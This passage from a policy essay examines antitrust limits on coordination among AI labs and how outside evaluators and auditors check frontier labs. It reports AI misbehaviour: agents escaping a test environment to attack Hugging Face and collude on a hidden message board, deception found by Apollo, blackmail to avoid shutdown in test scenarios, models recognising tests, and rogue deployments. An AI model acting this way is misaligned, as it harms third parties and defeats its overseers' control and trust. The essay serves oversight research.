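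American law makes it hard for firms to defend limits on competition as safety measures. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that they could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. One antitrust expert surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this decision arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety against lost competition at all. The labs might answer that certification improves competition. Buyers cannot tell a safe model from an unsafe one, so a lab that spends money on safety may lose sales to one that doesn't. A trustworthy certificate lets buyers reward the safer lab. This argument is about competition, so a court could weigh it without deciding how much delay human safety is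 worth.

Some testing agreements between labs are easier to defend than others. Suppose lab A could pass the verifier's test in March, lab B in May and lab C in September. If the labs agree that each may launch once its own model passes, A gains six months on C and every lab still has a reason to make good models quickly. If they agree that nobody launches until all three have passed, A must wait until September, and buyers lose the benefit of its faster work. The second agreement looks much more like a quota on progress, and a verifier that announced the common launch date would be in a position close to AC-Treuhand's.

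Even the first kind of agreement could exclude competitors. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a maker of gas heaters alleged that an industry association had refused its heaters a seal of approval after biased tests, and that gas companies in the association then refused to supply gas to anyone who used the heaters. The Supreme Court allowed the claim to proceed. A lab that failed an AI safety test could make a similar complaint if its rivals had helped to write the test, or if cloud providers had agreed not to host unapproved models. The labs would have a better defense if outsiders wrote the standard and ran the tests, any developer could apply, and every lab was free to adopt stricter rules.

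American officials have shown little sympathy for a broader exemption. After Anthropic's chief executive asked for permission to coordinate a slower pace of AI development, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson was giving a personal opinion, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* suggests the administration took much the same view. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The suspicion has some basis, because a rule that costs every lab the same amount hurts the smallest labs most.

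Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey also opposed an exemption, but many thought that official guidance would help. One preferred that the government regulate the labs directly. That would largely remove the antitrust problem, because a lab that waits for legally required approval isn't making an agreement with its rivals. Others suggested asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it intends to challenge a plan. Just Security objects that these letters often take months, which is too slow for urgent collaboration. The delay matters less for a verification scheme, which the labs would have to negotiate in writing anyway. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes allow the labs to coordinate more than the debate suggests.

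A favorable letter would not stop anyone else from suing, and in the United States a successful private plaintiff can recover three times its losses. By 21 September 2026, a lawsuit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The labs' public calls for restraint that month do not prove an agreement, since rivals can reach the same view separately. A signed commitment to wait for a verifier would prove one, and the labs would then have to argue that it was reasonable.

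## What do outside verifiers check at AI labs today?

Most outside verifiers at AI labs are evaluators who test a model, usually at the lab's invitation and often shortly before its release. They seldom see records of how the company itself behaved. This is starting to change. In 2026, METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision), twice examined how labs use AI internally. Six companies have also promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of the year, but none of these evaluators or auditors can stop a release.

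### Four evaluators

| Body | What it tests | When | Access | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | How long a task an agent can complete alone, and whether it might escape its developer's control | Before and after release, and sometimes while only the lab's staff use the model | Early versions, the model's written reasoning, the lab's answers to questions | The lab, then the public |
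| Apollo Research | Scheming, in which a model pursues a goal while hiding this from its developers | Mostly before release | Early versions, sometimes with written reasoning | The lab, then the public, often only in summary |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks, the strength of safeguards, loss of control | Before and after release | Early versions, versions without safeguards, unreleased safeguards | The lab and the British government; the public sees part |
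| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | National security risks, including cyber and biological ones, and security flaws | Before and after release | Early versions by agreement, or models that anyone can download | The lab and the US government; the public sees part |

METR is best known for measuring a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. The measure depends heavily on judgment. eWeek (2026) reports that METR estimated 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol if it counted attempts at cheating as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, which is beyond the range in which METR trusts its test. The two defensible ways of counting gave results that differed 24-fold, a problem that cartel auditors never faced when adding up sales.

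Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR has also begun to ask labs about themselves, and it had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers increased its confidence that the test results were not misleading. But the answers are self-reports, so if a lab trained its model on the test questions and denied it, METR would need other evidence to find out.

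In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of METR's findings, describes the pilot as assessing companies rather than particular models. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and answered a detailed questionnaire. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", which run without the company's permission, but could not make them robust against a serious effort to shut them down. Of all the work described here, this pilot most resembles a cartel intermediary's, because one outsider collected similar confidential information from four rivals. Unlike AC-Treuhand, which gave its tables only to its clients, METR published its report.

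METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) also classifies incidents at the labs by how far an agent exceeded its instructions and how much it did to conceal this.

Apollo Research, a British organization, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and found so much deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that version or even use it internally. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card, the document in which a lab describes a model and its tests. It released a later version and said it had largely fixed the problem.

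Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it decided that it could learn little without many more experiments. It received one early version on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. The model's output often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test, so good behavior was weak evidence of how it would act elsewhere.

The two government institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Since then, they have worked with OpenAI separately. AISI sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser for its user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. OpenAI could act on the institutes' findings because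 it received them in detail, but the public got only a rough description.

CAISI doesn't always need a lab's cooperation to evaluate its models. In September 2025 it published a comparison of models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek with American ones. It could run DeepSeek's models on its own computers because the lab had made them available for download. Most leading American labs keep their best models on their own servers, so an evaluator needs their cooperation to get more access than a customer has.

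An order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 gives the US government another way to see models early, through a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). The order encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access, while earlier drafts had proposed 90 (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). The government kept the framework for these reviews confidential, and in September a coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the president to release it. Without the framework, outsiders can't know what the reviewers test or what happens if a model does badly.

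### What OpenAI's testers agree to

The published terms of one lab give a clearer picture of how much freedom a private evaluator has. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of outside assessment:

- **Independent evaluation.** An outside group applies its own methods to an early version of a model. For GPT-5 these covered long tasks without supervision, scheming, laboratory planning and cyberattacks, among other risks.
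- **Methodology review.** Outsiders examine OpenAI's tests without repeating them. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible. Few outsiders have the equipment for such an experiment, so reviewers spent several weeks on OpenAI's methods and results. OpenAI recorded which of their recommendations it adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others.
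- **Expert probing.** Specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and fill in surveys. Biologists, for example, scored how much it would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

By default, testers receive a version of the model that OpenAI intends to release. If a test requires it, OpenAI may give them more access, such as to a model that answers any request or to the model's written reasoning. Access to the reasoning has helped testers find scheming and deliberate underperformance that they might otherwise have missed.

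In exchange, testers sign a non-disclosure agreement and must submit their work to OpenAI for approval before publishing it. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay testers, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result.

The contract excerpts OpenAI printed are stricter than this summary suggests. One makes the tester's work product and the terms of the agreement confidential, and allows the tester to use confidential information only for its work for OpenAI. Another, which has more exceptions, lifts most confidentiality duties after two years, though never for trade secrets, and lets researchers publish noncommercial work on publicly available versions.

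Those exceptions help least with unreleased models. Suppose an evaluator finds that an early version gives dangerous advice, and OpenAI fixes this before launch. The early version never becomes public, so the evaluator still needs OpenAI's written permission to describe what it found. Readers of the final report may learn that the released model is safe, but not how close OpenAI came to releasing a worse one.

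The terms also rule out anything like AC-Treuhand's main service. A tester that privately told Anthropic how OpenAI's unreleased model had performed would break its contract. It could disclose the result if a law or court required it, but would still have to try to limit the disclosure. A scheme to inform rivals would therefore need different contracts, even with the same evaluators.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

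In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behavior to discover that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

OpenAI asked for the outside analysis itself. In a 29 July update, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, would assess how the models had behaved. Other advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, were already helping to determine what had happened on the affected networks.

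Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked on site at OpenAI for six days in total. They aimed to gain an independent understanding of the models' behavior, according to the opening of their report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had planned for two days, but invited them back twice to examine more data and run more experiments. They took no payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, although OpenAI covered AI use that would have cost a customer about $400,000.

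They needed that much AI because the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. If all three investigators worked on all six days, each would have had to read nearly 4,000 messages a day, in addition to any records of what the agents did or thought. They relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself played a minor part in the incident. In one case, an AI analyst described a plainly deceptive act in misleadingly mild terms. The investigators found no specific evidence that it did this on purpose, but a cartel's auditor would have worried about a similar possibility if a member's own bookkeeper had summarized the accounts.

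*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) notes that OpenAI limited the investigation to 7–13 July. The investigators also could not question the model mainly responsible for the incident, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it afterwards. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access to it either. The investigators could read what the model had written but could not test whether it would behave the same way in slightly different circumstances.

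On 26 August, METR and Redwood published a 91-page report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its own 37-page account the same day. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the test scored them. OpenAI had the right to redact the investigators' report, but they stated at the top that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

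Commenters on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how useful *Brief independent investigation* was. One called the team far too small and complained that it could answer only seven set questions, which left out how the behavior arose and whether it was part of a wider pattern. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and refuse to invite METR next time. Others noted that OpenAI had twice extended the visit, and said the result was much better than an account from OpenAI alone.

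The critics have a good case that the scope was too narrow. METR itself had urged independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, and it could hardly provide one without access to the main model or to events outside a single week. But OpenAI did let outsiders read evidence embarrassing to the company, and they published conclusions that nobody could have drawn from testing a released product. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release, so an evaluator that tests models only before launch would never have seen it.

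### The White House accord

A month later, six companies agreed to make outside checks routine. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (SpaceX's AI division), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with President Trump (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *AISN #83* explains that the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

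Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text, which calls for four layers of controls and audits at each company:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
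2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim to hold the first meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Because the standards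 are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, the auditors may start before there is much to audit.

The accord does not specify who may stop a release. The board committee must ensure that the company fixes problems, and a committee that took this seriously might insist on a delay. OpenAI's board already has a safety committee that can hold back a model. But under the accord, a company could receive a bad report from its auditor, promise a fix and launch the model the next day, and the auditor would have no one outside the company to tell.

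Other gaps matter as much to rival labs. The auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", presumably by the company, so a lab with undemanding controls could pass more easily than a lab with ambitious ones. The text also doesn't specify how much the auditor may see, how long it has, or whether anyone outside the company will read its report. It includes a promise to give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but no duty to publish.

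No one announced a means of enforcing the commitments. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the deal "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law later. Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That board could eventually receive the auditors' findings.

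The six companies agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. Antitrust lawyers would want a strict agenda for such meetings, for the reasons given in the previous section. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who had called for suspicion of labs seeking antitrust exemptions, attended the December meeting as a vice chair of the task force. His presence may reassure the companies about the FTC, but it doesn't prevent a private lawsuit.

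### What the law requires

The European Union goes furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, in addition to their own evaluations. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. Developers that could not find one must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

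The developer reports the results to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, fine the developer, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. The evaluator can't stop a model. Meta declined to sign the code when it came out, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show their compliance in another way.

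California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires no outside assessment. A large developer must publish a safety framework that includes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its measures against them. When it releases a new model, it must also summarize to what extent outside evaluators were involved. A developer could in principle report that it used none. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

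SB 53 can still make a voluntary promise binding, because a developer that breaks its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a lab's framework says that an outside evaluator will test every major model, and the lab skips the test, the state's attorney general can sue. SB 53 gives the attorney general no such claim over a promise made only in the White House accord.

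New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. Lawmakers amended the act after the governor signed it, and it now closely follows California's law. Both laws require developers to explain their use of outside assessors, but neither requires them to hire any. The accord therefore calls for more outside assessment of American labs than either state's law does, but it sets no penalty for labs that fail to provide it.

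### Does anyone report to rival labs?

None of the four evaluators is known to share one lab's confidential results with another. Rivals can read the public reports and system cards, usually at or after a model's release. Some infrastructure operators may get early access to models under the June order, but this lets them test the models without giving them a verifier's findings about the labs. Under the accord, the auditor's report goes to the company's own board.

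The labs have exchanged results directly at least once, in 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI tested some of each other's released models with certain safeguards relaxed and both published their findings. This resembles the paper producer AWA's audit of Sarrió, except that the labs showed each other models rather than company records.

In the table below, the last column covers what the accord's text assigns to auditors, most of whom have yet to start.

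| Job | METR | Apollo Research | AISI and CAISI | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the figures | Test results, labs' answers and, in the August case, internal records | Test results | Test results and some information from labs | Evidence about a company's controls |
| Check them | Partly, by comparing a lab's claims with its own tests and, in August, with records | Tests models, but does not audit company records | Test models and safeguards, but do not audit company records | Yes, this is their main task |
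| Compute a result | Time horizons and written judgments of risk | Written judgments about scheming | Scores, reports of flaws and written judgments | A judgment on whether the controls work |
| Decide who sees it | Publishes, but may need the lab's approval | Same | Decide jointly with labs or within government | Report to the board committee; no rule on publication |
| Mediate disputes between labs | No | No | No | No |
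| Keep the records | Own results, within limits set by contract | Same | Own results, under government rules and agreements with labs | Not specified |

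## Can findings about rival labs be compared?

Producers that reported to AC-Treuhand all measured tin stabilizer sales in tonnes, and each sale left an invoice. AI labs have no agreed unit for "safe enough" and no similar record of it. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* notes that AI developers view risks differently and have no standard measures for them, so audit results are hard to compare. Even a verifier allowed to tell every lab about every other might therefore have few comparable findings to share.

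### Four kinds of claim

How well rivals can compare findings depends on what the labs have claimed. The table starts with the easiest kind.

| Claim | Example | What a verifier needs | Can rivals compare the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A countable fact | The lab ran a certain test before release, or used a certain amount of computing power | Logs and dated records | Yes, if the labs count in the same way |
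| Compliance with the lab's own framework | The lab followed its own rules for a release | Records, interviews and a reading of what the rules mean | Only how well each lab kept its word |
| Compliance with a common standard | The model scored below an agreed limit on an agreed test | The means to run the test or repeat the lab's run | Yes, if the test conditions match |
| A judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable | The safeguards make the model safe enough to release | Expert opinion on all the evidence | Barely, unless the same experts judge every lab |

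Countable facts about a lab, such as its training runs, are the closest equivalent to a cartel member's sales in tonnes. A verifier can check the runs that a lab lists, but the lab can't easily prove that there were no others, just as a cartel member couldn't prove that it had made no other sales. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to take most claims about computing power on trust, except in the deepest audits.

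Rival labs would most like to know whether each other's remaining risk is acceptable, but that is a matter of expert judgment. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same material. If two auditors often disagree about one lab, a difference between their verdicts on two labs is weak evidence that the labs differ.

### The AI Assurance Levels

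Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI audits but doesn't perform them. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published when AVERI launched in January 2026, defines an audit as third-party verification of a company's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both depend on deep, secure access to nonpublic information.

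The proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much confidence they justify.

| Level | Time and access | What a reader may conclude | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Several versions of one system, the company's written statements, some interviews | Standard tests found no glaring problem in this system | Abilities that take skill to draw out, practices that differ from the documents, undisclosed models |
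| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least. Some access to the models' inner workings, samples of logs, computing and decision records, interviews across the company | The company's own tests gave the results it reported, and it followed its release rules in the cases examined | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to all models and authority to examine anything | The company has made no major training run that it failed to disclose | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties |
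| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Checks on hardware, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) describes AAL-1 as similar to the outside evaluations labs already use. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardizing methods. With enough investment, they thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they were unsure about both dates. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

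The estimates of audit costs are very rough: $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. These sums are small compared with a leading lab's budget, so access and expertise are probably greater obstacles than cost.

Rivals who suspect one another of cheating would have reason to want more than AAL-2. An auditor at that level assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it and that the areas it samples are typical of the rest. Such an audit could miss something like the tonnage that Ajinomoto hid in Thailand.

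### Same level, different risk

An assurance level describes how confident the auditor is, not how safe the lab is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. If two labs both advertise an AAL-2 audit, a reader knows only that the two audits were about equally thorough.

Even two favorable findings at the same level can conceal a difference. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an audit is right about the part it examined but misleading about the whole company. Suppose auditors reach the same favorable AAL-1 conclusion about the main chatbots of labs A and B. B could still be the riskier company for any of these reasons:

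- B's staff also use an unreleased model with wider permissions, which the auditors never saw.
- A week after the audit, B connects its chatbot to a new tool or loosens a filter.
- Both chatbots refuse harmful requests in conversation, but B also builds its model into an agent that can complete a harmful task through a long series of steps.
- B protects its public product well but stores its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, carelessly. A thief could run the model without any of the safeguards that the auditors tested.

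An AAL-2 audit would rule out some of these errors. The auditor would check, for example, that customers were using the model it had examined. But audits can differ in scope. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI, but a particular audit may cover only some of these, so one lab's AAL-2 audit might deal with cyberattacks while another's deals with the theft of weights.

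Rivals would therefore need to know the scope and date of each audit as well as its level. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse when the conditions behind them change, but acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change should require a new assessment.

### Two labs, two thresholds

Suppose labs A and B test their models on the same set of hacking tasks. A's framework requires extra safeguards for any model that completes more than 20 per cent of the tasks, and B's sets the limit at 50 per cent. A's model completes 18 per cent and B's completes 40 per cent. Neither lab adds safeguards, and an honest auditor finds that both have followed their frameworks.

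A rival who sees that both labs passed learns that they kept their promises, but not that B's model completed more than twice as many hacking tasks as A's. The results become more misleading if A's next model completes 25 per cent of them and A again adds nothing, because A then fails its audit while B passes with a model that is much better at hacking.

| | A's current model | A's next model | B's model |
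|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 18 per cent | 25 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Lab's own threshold | 20 per cent | 20 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Result against own threshold | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Result against a common threshold of 30 per cent | Pass | Pass | Fail |

With a common threshold of 30 per cent, both of A's models pass and B's fails, so the results reflect the models' measured ability. A common threshold also removes an incentive for labs to promise less. When auditors check each lab only against its own framework, a lab that promises less can pass more easily.

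No detailed common standard exists yet. Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted audit criteria that were specific enough, and noted that existing laws mostly require a company to have a safety policy without dictating much of its content. The White House accord's minimum standards, due in January 2027, cover each company's internal controls, so they may not provide the missing common standard.

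A common threshold also needs a common test procedure. Suppose A's current model has an 18 per cent chance of completing any task on a single attempt, which is low enough to pass. If the tester allows five attempts and requires only one success, the model's expected score rises to 63 per cent (1 − 0.82⁵) and it fails. The real increase would probably be smaller, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again.

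### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface and compared them with its GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested those four OpenAI models.

OpenAI's results show how much a ranking can depend on the scoring:

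- **Factual questions.** Without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of questions. OpenAI's models answered more often and got more right, but also more wrong.
- **Jailbreaks.** These are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but after checking many answers by hand, OpenAI attributed most of the gap to mistakes by its automatic grader. The grader often marked a tactful refusal as a failure, and this happened more often with Claude.
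- **Scheming.** OpenAI ran each of 13 scenarios 100 times and counted how often a model misbehaved or lied about it. It found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

On one of the factual tests, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the Claude models. If two models are each right half the time when they answer, then out of 100 questions, a model that refuses 70 gives 15 wrong answers and a model that never refuses gives 50. The model that refuses more misleads users less often, but it also gives 35 fewer right answers. OpenAI considered a refusal better than an error. That is a reasonable value judgment, but another tester could choose differently.

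Anthropic's half included a fictional scenario in which a model could blackmail a person to avoid shutdown. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*, o3 tried this in 9 per cent of runs and o4-mini in 1 per cent. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, adds that an AI investigator ran 50 open-ended investigations of each model, each about 100 turns long. Overall, o3 seemed better behaved than Claude Opus 4, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than Claude to help with misuse. The model o3 also had the highest rate of unnecessary refusals, at about 4 per cent in extreme cases, compared with less than 1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.

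OpenAI said it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", because it knew its own models better and had different access to them. It also cautioned against sweeping claims based on the results, and the conditions of the two sets of tests justify that caution.

| Condition | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Whose weaknesses shaped the tests | Almost all the scheming scenarios targeted OpenAI's smaller reasoning models | The blackmail scenarios reflected known tendencies of Claude |
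| Who graded the answers | An automatic grader that made more mistakes about Claude on the jailbreak test | Mostly Claude models, which could bring their own biases |
| Settings | Left out "developer messages", an extra layer of instructions that Claude lacks | Used a text format that may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage |
| Access | Public interface, with some safeguards relaxed | Some tests relied on writing the start of a model's answer for it, which OpenAI doesn't let outside users do |

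The settings could greatly affect the results. In one test, the models had to act as math tutors and resist students' attempts to get the answer. When OpenAI included a developer message, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI excluded those scores from the main comparison because Claude had no equivalent to the developer message. Excluding them made the test conditions more similar, but less representative of how many businesses use OpenAI's models.

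### What would a neutral tester have improved?

A neutral tester could have used one set of tests and one grader for all six models, and looked equally hard for weaknesses in each. It could also have had people recheck a sample of answers from each company, which would have caught grading mistakes that affected some companies more than others. OpenAI noted that the exercise needed more standardization, and suggested that the American and British government institutes could help.

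A neutral tester would still have had to decide how to score refusals and whether to allow developer messages. It could have avoided some of the suspicion by announcing these choices before seeing results, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. It would also have known each model less well than the lab that made it, so it might have missed more problems. That would matter less for a comparison if it missed them at the same rate for every lab.

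Later work has solved some of these problems. Anthropic (2026) ran the same simulations on its own models and on those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. However, the other five developers were still being tested by a competitor.

The pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes closer to a neutral comparison, because one outsider assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. But METR's main conclusion, about rogue deployments, applied to AI companies in general. A lab deciding whether to trust a particular rival would need separate findings on each company.

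### Do the tests measure the right thing?

Even a neutral test can fail to measure real behavior. UK AISI tested models in 297 scenarios where they acted as research agents inside AI companies, and had AI graders and people review the results. It still advised caution in interpreting them, partly because the scenarios covered only a limited range of misbehavior. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, a concern that arose with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

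A flawed test can still rank labs correctly if it is equally flawed for all of them. Suppose lab A's model misbehaves in 6 per cent of real tasks and lab B's in 3 per cent. A test that misses a third of each model's misbehavior would give rates of 4 per cent and 2 per cent, which are too low but in the right proportion. If the test instead misses half of A's misbehavior and none of B's, it gives 3 per cent for both, even though A's model misbehaves twice as often.

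This could happen, for example, if A had trained its model on the test questions. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to promise not to look at, keep or train on an auditor's questions without permission. They also suggest that auditors include distinctive material, called "canary data", in the tests, which can later reveal whether a model was trained on those tests.

### The case against a single standard

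A common standard could make labs easier to compare and still make AI less safe. Brundage and colleagues want common criteria but give two reasons for caution. People who have to meet a target tend to work on the number instead of what it was supposed to measure (Goodhart's law), and standards bodies often take years to revise a rule, while AI can change substantially within months.

The common threshold of 30 per cent shows how a poor measure could do harm. It limits a model's hacking skill but does not measure the safeguards that keep customers from using that skill. Suppose half of all hacking requests get past A's safeguards and one in 50 gets past B's. If the safeguards work equally well on every task, an attacker who tries each task once succeeds on 9 per cent of them with A's current model (half of 18) and on 0.8 per cent with B's (a fiftieth of 40). B fails the standard although its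 product is much harder to misuse, and the standard gives A no reason to improve its safeguards.

Testing only the finished product would have the opposite flaw, because someone who stole B's weights could use the model without its safeguards. A good standard would need to cover the model's hacking ability, its safeguards and the security of its weights. The right balance between them may change as models improve.

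Brundage and colleagues respond that the goals should stay stable while the methods change. They cite the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies and sets general principles for their work. For AI, the stable goal might be that ordinary customers cannot use a model to carry out serious cyberattacks. Auditors could then replace the hacking tasks used in testing whenever models or attackers became too advanced for them.

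If one auditor uses this year's tasks and another uses last year's, their scores shouldn't be compared directly. If auditors may choose their own methods, a company can also look for a lenient auditor, as Brundage and colleagues recognize. A customer choosing a chatbot might accept some inconsistency, but a lab that has delayed a product on condition that its rivals do the same would find it harder to accept.

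As a compromise, every lab could take the same short set of tests in the same period, while auditors also investigate freely and report those findings separately. When the tests change, the labs could take the old and new versions together once, so that readers can see whether a lab's score changed because of the model or the test.

Goodhart's problem would remain without a common standard. A lab can train its models to meet its own thresholds just as easily as shared ones, and it also chooses where to set its own.

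## Can a lab be checked without exposing its secrets?

A producer that showed AC-Treuhand its sales figures gave away information that would soon be out of date. An AI lab has secrets that can stay valuable for much longer:

- Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model without paying to train it.
- Details of the model's architecture and training methods would help a rival build something similar.
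- From test results for an unreleased model, rivals could learn what product to expect.
- Records of how a model misbehaved may contain customers' private conversations.

The verifier may also need to keep its test questions secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a model that has seen the questions to a student who has peeked at the exam paper. A lab can cause this unintentionally if it stores the verifier's questions and later trains a model on them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 31 models that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training data of about half.

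### What each kind of finding requires

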